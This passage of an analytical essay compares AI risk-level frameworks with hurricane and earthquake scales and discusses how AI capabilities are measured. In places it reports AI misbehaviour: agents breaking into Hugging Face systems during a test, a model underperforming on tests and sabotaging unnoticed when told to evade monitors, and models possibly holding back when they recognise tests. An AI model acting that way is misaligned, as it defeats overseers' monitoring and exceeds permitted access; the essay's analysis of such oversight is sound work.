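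The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a category that starts at 50 deaths covers a range of

log₁₀(8,300,000,000 / 50) ≈ 8.2

powers of ten. A scale with tenfold steps would need nine levels to cover it. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 1,000 or more, its definition covers nearly seven powers of ten, or seven such levels. Level 7 on the nuclear scale looks narrow by comparison, since Chernobyl was only 108 times its lower limit.

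This does not necessarily make the laws badly designed. California's definition determines which risks a large developer must plan for and write about, and that duty covers a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 60 million alike. The argument against adding a Category 6 for hurricanes applies here, because a higher category would add nothing to a duty the threshold has already triggered.

The argument fails when someone must decide how much protection to demand. Suppose two models each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which would kill 60 people in one case and 60 million in the other. The expected deaths are 0.06 and 60,000, respectively. An official might reasonably allow the first model with ordinary precautions and forbid the second, but both count as a "catastrophic risk" under the law.

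Penalties and deadlines have upper limits as well. California's fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. Under the European Code, a company has ten days to send its first report about a death linked to its model, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline therefore depends on the kind of harm, but it is the same for one death as for ten thousand.

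### Proposals for dividing the range

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed definitions under which an AI "incident" causes harm, a "serious incident" causes death or other grave harm, and a "disaster" disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope with its own resources. Whether an event is a disaster therefore depends partly on whom it affects. An attack that overwhelmed a small island might be manageable for a large country, so the OECD's terms resemble an earthquake's intensity more than its magnitude. "Disaster" still covers events of any size from one overwhelmed town upwards.

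Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, cover only loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They grade it by severity and duration. A "deviation" is a failure with limited consequences. In a "bounded" loss of control, people could still regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. In a "strict" loss of control, they could not regain it.

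The division is based on whether people can recover, which is a real change in the situation, rather than on a round number of deaths. Strict loss of control has no upper limit, but it doesn't need to separate one case of permanent, worldwide loss of control from another, because both would probably call for the same response, which is to put preventing them above almost everything else. Simpson made this argument for stopping at Category 5, and it is more convincing for an irreversible catastrophe than for wind.

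Other researchers want to set a limit that no benefit could justify crossing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2025) suggests thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Most AI companies define their thresholds by capabilities, but regulators of dangerous industries often use probabilities.

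Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Regulators often extend a point like this into a line, so that accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as unlikely. For an accident that kills *N* people, the highest tolerable chance per year is then

*F* = 0.01 / *N*.

The rule limits the yearly chance of an event that kills 50 people to 1 in 5,000, and of one that kills 5 million to 1 in 500 million. It has no top category, so it can't run out of levels. But for an event that kills everyone in the world, the limit is about 1 in 800 billion. Estimates of probabilities that small are meaningless, so nobody could show whether an AI model met the limit.

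A practical scheme could combine the approaches, using tenfold steps in deaths where experience supports the estimates and a final category for irreversible harm. This would separate 60 deaths from 60 million without assigning degrees to extinction.

### Whether early definitions describe the right thing

The best evidence for defining levels early comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI wrote the threshold in December 2023, when no model was close to reaching it, and kept nearly the same wording in April 2025. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the threshold. Outsiders could compare that statement with a definition more than two years old, so they did not have to wonder whether the company had written the definition to suit Astra.

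Testers could apply the definition because they could check whether a model found unknown flaws in well-defended software and turned them into working attacks without help. Astra did both against a browser and an operating system. Fujita's F6 had no such test. This contrast suggests that a definition written in advance should name an observable act, even if nobody has yet seen a model perform it.

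Much of OpenAI's first framework did not last as well. In 2023 it covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. By April 2025 the company had removed persuasion, including its Critical level, because it said those risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It had also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research and split autonomy into several capabilities, setting thresholds only for self-improvement. Of the original four categories, only cybersecurity remained intact.

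An early definition can also direct attention to the wrong danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not placed any model at Critical, the top level of its framework, and the framework had treated the setting where the break-in happened lightly. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other internal runs in which models used tools, and concluded that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

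Raman and colleagues answer the general objection by recommending "good, not perfect" thresholds, since the data will be poor while capabilities keep changing. A company can correct a bad threshold once it learns more, as the engineers corrected Fujita's wind speeds. The Hugging Face incident is also a weak argument against defining upper levels. It shows that OpenAI needed stricter rules for models at High and for its own test environments, and leaving Critical undefined would not have produced those rules.

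The harm from a mistaken definition depends on what the level triggers. F6 to F12 triggered nothing, so Fujita's errors there were harmless. But if a level requires a company to halt development, a definition that is too broad will stop work that poses little danger, and the company will be tempted to rewrite it just when it applies. If the definition is too narrow, a dangerous model can fall just below the level while people take the absence of a Critical rating as reassurance. A Critical level could also make High sound milder, just as some worry a Category 6 would do to Category 5.

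These drawbacks grow as definitions move further from anything yet observed. OpenAI's persuasion level failed after 16 months and Anthropic's test for autonomous replication after 13, though both described models only a few steps ahead. A detailed definition of a model five levels beyond today's would be guesswork, like the tornado level set at the speed of sound. The European rule calls for only one empty tier at a time, which is about as far ahead as the record of early definitions can support. Companies would do better to add that tier when they start training a model than in the weeks before release.

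## Whether a higher level changes what people do

Defining a level early is worthwhile only if someone acts differently when an event or a model reaches it. Meteorologists who oppose a Category 6 say it wouldn't change what the public does, because a Category 5 warning already tells people to leave. AI developers designed their levels to trigger safeguards, and since May 2025 they have placed several models in higher levels.

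### How people use hurricane categories

Many people decide whether to evacuate based on the storm's category, Jennifer Collins says in Guzzo's *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys that Collins and others ran after Hurricanes Laura and Sally in 2020. Some respondents said they usually leave only for Category 3 or above. Sally came ashore as a Category 2 with about 30 inches of rain, and many of them said the rain took them by surprise.

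The line between Categories 2 and 3 changes what these people do because they use it to decide whether to leave. They would have no such rule for a Category 6, and anyone who leaves at Category 3 would already be gone.

After Hurricane Irma hit the US Virgin Islands with winds of about 185 mph, residents told reporters that it deserved a Category 6 because nobody had adequately warned them about the wind, according to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia. Irma would have just reached Lin's Category 6 threshold of 184 mph but not Wehner and Kossin's 192. The residents had already lived through the storm when they said this, so it is weak evidence of whether a Category 6 warning would have changed what they did.

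### An experiment with a six-level scale

Collins's Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale has a Category 6, but it rates storm surge and rain as well as wind. Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues designed it for local warnings before landfall (*Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones*, 2021). A storm's category normally matches that of its worst hazard, but it goes up by one if two hazards share a category of 3 or more. Hurricane Debby in 2024 never passed Category 1 on the official scale but would have been a Category 3 on this one, mostly because of its rain, according to Axios' *Why a USF researcher says hurricane categories need an overhaul* (2025).

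Mol and colleagues tested whether the type of category shown changes how people respond to hurricane warnings. They surveyed 4,000 residents of states along the Gulf and East coasts in the autumn of 2024, when no storm was threatening the mainland, and published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant read warnings about ten invented storms approaching an invented home city. Everyone received the same wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall totals. One randomly chosen group also saw the official wind category, and the other saw a category for each hazard plus a combined category. After each warning, participants named the main hazard and rated how likely they were to evacuate, from 1 to 5.

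| Result | Official wind scale | Combined scale |
|---|---|---|
| Storms, out of ten, whose main hazard people identified | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intent to evacuate for four storms that the combined scale put at least two categories higher | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intent to evacuate for two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The rise in the second row is small, about 0.18 standard deviations, partly because the wind group, who had also read the surge and rainfall figures, already averaged 4.1 out of 5. The fall in the third row is about 0.32 standard deviations.

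Nearly all of the combined scale's effect came from counting more hazards. People got better at naming the main hazard because the scale rated surge and rain separately, which a five-level scale could also do. Of the four storms behind the rise in evacuation intent, three moved from Category 1 or 3 to Category 5, and only one reached Category 6. That storm had a 20-foot surge, 31 inches of rain and winds of 145 mph, which made it a Category 4 on the official scale. Counting the surge and rain would have raised it to Category 5 without a new level, so Category 6 added only the step from 5 to 6. The experiment did not test the same storm labelled Category 5.

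None of the ten storms had Category 5 winds either, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to Wehner and Kossin's Category 6, which is based on wind alone.

The fall in intent is more relevant to the dispute over Category 6, because critics fear that a higher top level would make the levels below it sound mild. Mol and colleagues had predicted no difference for those two storms, a Category 2 and a Category 3. Their explanation is that "8 feet" of surge sounds frightening until people see it labeled Category 2. But a 3 may also sound milder on a scale that runs to 6. The group that saw the longer scale also saw the extra labels, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

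The fall might even be an improvement if the people who decided to stay were in little danger. Many people start to leave at Category 3, though, and Mol and colleagues want more research on it. Of the hurricanes that made landfall between 1996 and 2018, 30 percent would have kept their category on the combined scale and 31 percent would have risen by two or more categories. The scale could therefore discourage people from leaving about as often as it encourages them to leave.

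Participants who had been through a hurricane were less inclined to leave than others. This fits Jennifer Marlon's view that coastal residents rely too much on past storms, but it doesn't show that a new category would correct this. All the participants were also describing what they would do in imaginary storms, and real evacuations cost money and mean missing days of work.

### What developers did when a model reached a higher level

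A developer's staff have less freedom than a coastal family, since their company's own policy tells them what a level requires.

| Model and level | Grounds | What the developer switched on | What it delayed or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule the level out | Filters for weapons-related requests, monitoring, over 100 security controls | Help with long weapons-related tasks |
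| ChatGPT agent, High in biology, 2025 | Precaution | OpenAI's High safeguards for biology | Answers that could help make weapons |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Precaution | Safety training, automated monitoring, identity checks for advanced uses | Access through the API (the interface for other companies' software) |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Doubt in August, test results by September | Encryption of saved models, monitoring of all agent work, alignment tests before internal use | Some training, parts of the release, advanced cybersecurity work for most users |
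| GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in cybersecurity, November 2026 | Test results | Detection and blocking of misuse | Access for everyone except approved customers |

The first three ratings were all precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

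Some of the new security measures were specific to AI. For example, Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to prepare these measures when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. The named level gave staff something to build towards, which is good evidence that defining a level in advance can change behaviour.

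OpenAI used nearly the same words in both areas. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, and did the same with GPT-5. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this as precaution.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings allow a rough comparison of models below High with models at High. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* put that model below High but predicted that others would soon reach it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated its successor as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI accompanied the new rating with what it called its most comprehensive set of cybersecurity safeguards yet. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*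 announced a trial program that ties access to advanced functions to a user's identity. OpenAI also held back API access until it could enable it safely, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose listed author is an AI model. The models had also improved, so OpenAI might have added some of these measures without the rating, but the timing suggests that the rating mattered.

In August 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT for everyone, including people who don't pay, with models it treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The safeguards stayed in place, but the High rating no longer restricted who could use a model.

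Google DeepMind's closest public case is Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, the model reached an "alert threshold" for cybersecurity, an early warning set below the critical capability level. Google DeepMind kept its existing protections active. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so crossing that level should produce a less visible change at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI.

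### What the Critical rating changed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had stronger evidence and rated the model Critical. Astra had found two previously unknown flaws during a test built from 20 recent flaws in browser software, and it had taken over a computer by getting the browser to open a single file.

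Outside testers were less sure. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra High. OpenAI relied on its own tests, which supported the stricter rating.

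The rating's effect on what OpenAI did is harder to judge, because a security incident came first. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which happened before anyone suspected that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the controls on training and testing to the incident, and a further round of security to the possible Critical rating. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August while OpenAI raised its security requirements. Outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI would have done after the incident alone.

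The clause requiring OpenAI to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards never forced a complete stop, because OpenAI published the rating and the safeguards in the same post. The delays came earlier, while the company was still unsure of the rating. A rule that applied only after proof would not have covered the weeks when caution was most useful.

Two days after the rating, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards could also interrupt ordinary users' work unrelated to cybersecurity.

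GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, turned 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It and Astra are both rated Critical, the highest level, but OpenAI sold Astra widely and limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. OpenAI didn't need a higher level to treat them differently, just as engineers don't need a Category 6 to design for a 205 mph wind. Opponents of extra levels can fairly cite this case, but it covers only decisions by the company that holds the test results. A government that required outside testing of every Critical model would have no official way to require more when a stronger one was released.

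### Whether the next safeguards exist

A higher severity level can change what a developer does only if there is something more to do. Once a framework requires level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights, a higher severity level cannot require a higher security level. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

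RAND's security scale defines each level of defence by the attacker it should withstand, up to the strongest attackers RAND considered. Google DeepMind's highest recommendation is level 4, for models that fully automate AI research. Anthropic recommends about the same level for the industry's most dangerous models. Only level 5 is higher, and RAND judged it impossible for now. If a company defined two more capability levels above automated research, it could require level 5 security for the first but would have no higher security level to require for the second.

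The family near the beach is in the same position once it has decided to leave. But the developer can also choose not to build the model. A level for risks that no safeguard can handle is useful if it triggers that decision, and OpenAI's framework still contains such a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up most of its own promise to pause, so a new top level in its policy would trigger less.

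RAND's scale also covers only theft, whereas about half of the safeguards OpenAI activated for Astra are meant to stop the model itself from taking harmful actions. They work mainly by having other software read Astra's written reasoning and stop suspicious work. This monitoring became less effective as the model improved. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade the monitors, could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in ordinary tests, so OpenAI relied more on the model behaving well and less on catching misbehaviour. Future models at Critical may need a different safeguard even though their level will be the same.

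OpenAI has started work on the Critical level in biology, which no model has reached. It is writing four scenarios of how an expert might use a model to create a new pathogen, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. So far this work has lengthened the list of safeguards under consideration. The company is making real preparations, as happened with ASL-3, but none of these safeguards is ready to use yet.

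### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could test the effect of a higher hurricane category by giving one group warnings on the current five-level scale and another group warnings on a scale that adds a Category 6 for winds above 192 mph. Both groups would read about a 165 mph storm, which is a Category 5 on either scale, and a 200 mph storm, which is a Category 6 only on the new one. Comparing the groups' responses to the first storm would show whether the added level makes a Category 5 sound milder. Comparing their responses to the second would show whether the Category 6 label changes what people do.

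Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the new label raised intent to evacuate for the strongest storms from 4.1 to a perfect 5, a gain of 0.9. There have been about 38 ordinary Category 5 storms for each stronger one, so a loss of 0.9 / 38, or 0.024 points, on each ordinary storm would cancel the gain. Answers in Mol and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.95, judging by their statistics. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group then gives

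*n* ≈ 16 × (0.95 / 0.024)² ≈ 25,000.

The stronger storms do about four times the damage. If evacuating for them therefore counted four times as much, a loss of 0.095 would cancel the gain, and 1,600 people per group would be enough. The answer depends partly on how much worse people think the strongest storms are.

Real behaviour would be better evidence than intentions. Reef managers have had the extra coral alert levels since December 2023. A survey of their response plans could show whether any of them now do something at Level 4 that they don't do at Level 2.

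Evidence is missing on what AI developers would have done without the level. They could supply some of it by publishing, before testing a model, what each level would make them do, and later recording the date and reason for each safeguard. A recorded reason of "could not rule out Critical" would suggest that the level prompted the safeguard, while "Hugging Face incident" would suggest that it did not. It would also help to see a developer withdraw a level, especially if it then loosened its controls, because that would show that the rating was driving the safeguards. Anthropic has said it might remove ASL-3 protections from a model that turned out not to need them.

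## Whether measurement can reach beyond what has been observed

A higher level can't change what anyone does unless someone can tell that a model has reached it. Seismologists could replace their saturated scales because seismic moment keeps increasing with the size of the earthquake and instruments can still record it. AI developers mostly rely on tests, and a test gives little information about a model that passes it.

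### What a perfect score shows

Suppose a model passes all 50 tasks in a test. If its true success rate on such tasks were *p*, the chance of 50 passes in a row would be *p*⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94,

so we can be 95 percent confident that the model succeeds on at least 94 percent of tasks like these. Passing 300 such tasks would raise the figure to 99 percent. Neither result says anything about harder tasks. A model that can only just pass and one that is far beyond the test both score 50 out of 50.

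This matters because developers mostly use tests to show that a model is below a threshold. To do that, they need an upper limit on its ability, which only failures can provide. If a model passes 5 of 20 hard tasks, we can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds on fewer than half of such tasks, but not if it passes 6. A model that passes all 20 may or may not be dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that it isn't.

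Developers have already reached the limits of some of their tests. Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and by February 2026 its models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) saturate within years or even months.

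### METR's 16-hour limit

METR's best-known measure has no highest value. It rates a model by how hard a task the model can manage, rather than by how many tasks it passes, and measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means that it should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. GPT-5 itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

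We also need failures to draw the curve. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 tasks that take people 8 hours. The table shows the time horizon we get by drawing the curve through that result and the agent's result on twenty 16-hour tasks.

| Passes out of 20 at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 | 32 hours |
| 16 | 52 hours |
| 17 | 215 hours |

Two extra passes make the estimate almost seven times larger, because the crossing point lies beyond every task the agent has tried. METR fits its curve to all its tasks at once, which makes the estimate more stable, but for the strongest models it still depends heavily on a few long tasks.

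METR has been trying to add long tasks faster than models learn to do them. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The expansion cut the upper limit of the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Then Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR could say only that the model's horizon was between 5 and 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported in April. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

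That interval covers 3.7 doublings. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the uncertainty about this model equaled about 15 months of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

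Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. Twenty tasks of 160 hours, each attempted by three experts, would take 9,600 hours, or about five years of one person's work. If models' time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months.

On 20 November METR published an updated measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these can measure models more capable than today's, but people have to judge the results, so the scores depend on the judges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring these abilities is also becoming more difficult.

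### How overlapping tests join into one scale

Another approach is to combine many tests, so that a harder one takes over where an easier one runs out. Ho and colleagues, from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different exams. Its basic equation is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

*P* is the share of a test that the model gets right, θ is the model's ability, and *b* is the test's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model scores 50 percent. The slope *a* says how sharply scores rise around that point. Rearranged, the equation gives ability from a score:

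θ = *b* + ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) / *a*.

Suppose three models have taken two tests between them. Let *a* be 1 for both tests, and let the easy test have a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 90% | 25% | 2.2 |
| C | Not taken | 75% | 4.4 |

Model B took both tests, so we can use it to compare models A and C, which have never taken the same test. B scored 90 percent on the easy test, which places it at ln 9, or 2.2. It scored 25 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3.3, which is ln 3, or 1.1, above B. Model C is 1.1 above the hard test, at 4.4. The equation also predicts that C would score 99 percent on the easy test, where it would be almost impossible to tell from a stronger model.

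Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

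The index has no highest value, but it can't place a model that passes every task. When *P* is 1, the fraction *P* / (1 − *P*) is infinite, and a larger θ always fits at least as well as a smaller one. The perfect score on 50 tasks gives only a lower limit, a success rate of 94 percent, which corresponds to an ability 2.8 units above the test's difficulty when the slope is 1. The model's ability could be any distance above that. The calculation still produces a number because Ho and colleagues add a small penalty for extreme values, and for a model at the ceiling the penalty largely determines that number. In March 2026 METR had to correct a mistake in its own penalty, which had affected its published time horizons.

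Adding a harder test helps only if some models do reasonably well on it. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every score on them is close to zero. So the scale is least certain at the top, where certainty matters most for safety decisions. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4 that extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it.

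The size of a step on the index also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. With the equation above, a model that scores 99.9 percent is 3.1 times as far above a test's difficulty as one that scores 90 percent. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which statisticians also use, it is 2.4 times as far. The choice of curve hardly affects the order of the models, but it does affect claims about how quickly they improve. Epoch AI finds that progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Both show an acceleration, but its exact size is uncertain.

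Seismic moment doesn't have this weakness, because doubling the area that broke doubles the moment whichever curve is used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes a related comparison between METR's measure, which is tied to human working time, a quantity outside the model, and Epoch's index, which drops that link so that it can combine many kinds of test.

Ho and colleagues connected the two measures. Across the models that had both,

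time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69θ − 4.58),

and the fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). We can use this to check a short extrapolation. A horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an ability of 3.10, which is 0.45 above GPT-5. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so they should have got there in about ten months. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025 and posted its 16-hour notice nine months later. A longer extrapolation is much less certain. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues project a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30.

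### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the measure that most resembles seismic moment. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The same calculation works for the weakest model and the strongest, so nobody has to write harder tasks as models improve.

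In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for the first time. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone.

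In its reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic published its own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the text used for measurement. A cap on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, according to a summary by the Japanese news site oaoage, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The summary also gives figures for how much loss misses.

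| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch's, which Anthropic introduced in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models learned to reason at length during that time. The old surface-wave magnitudes failed in much the same way, because the extra energy of a great earthquake went into waves they didn't measure.

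Comparing losses across companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 130 has 0.77, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would fix that particular problem if everyone used the same text.

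Some people still support basing limits on loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to computing power, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan wants developers to track several things, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share the data with each other.

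### General ability and specific dangers

Even a perfect measure of general ability would not measure danger. The Epoch index draws on five groups of tests, none of them about weapons or hacking: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (work that takes a model many steps), knowledge and writing. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models show the reverse. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several powers of ten. Even within software, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third.

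Still, the general number is informative. Ho and colleagues' model predicted results with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. A jump in general ability is therefore a good reason to test for specific dangers, but it can't replace those tests.

Danger may also increase much more abruptly than ability. Suppose an attack has 20 equally difficult steps and the attacker must get every one right. The table uses the same equation, with a slope of 1.

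| Ability above the difficulty of a step | Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1% |
| 2.9 | 95% | 36% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 82% |

Ability rises by similar amounts from row to row. The attack stays practically impossible after the first gain, then becomes likely over the next two. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which makes the chance of success rise less steeply, but a smooth line on an index can still hide a change like this.

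Pachocki similarly says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at a loss below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.70. But he writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This is the strongest objection to using loss as a severity scale. The magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku was a surprise, but seismologists knew roughly what an earthquake of that size would do, whereas nobody knows what abilities a model will have at a loss of 0.69.

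### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's case that misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, pose little risk. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models.

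The claim about covert abilities depends on an upper limit on what the models can do, and an evaluation cannot establish that limit once models reach its top score. The argument from experience assumes that the next model will behave like earlier ones, and that assumption is less safe after a large jump in ability.

Anthropic acknowledges part of this in its report, listing as limitations that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that knows it is being tested might hold back, in which case its failures wouldn't show the limit of what it can do.

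The review is weak evidence on whether current methods would notice a greater danger. METR describes it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. METR could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could do little to check its measurements. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had far more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. More access would help outside reviewers, but they would still lack the measure they need, because nobody has one.

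### What to do when a test runs out

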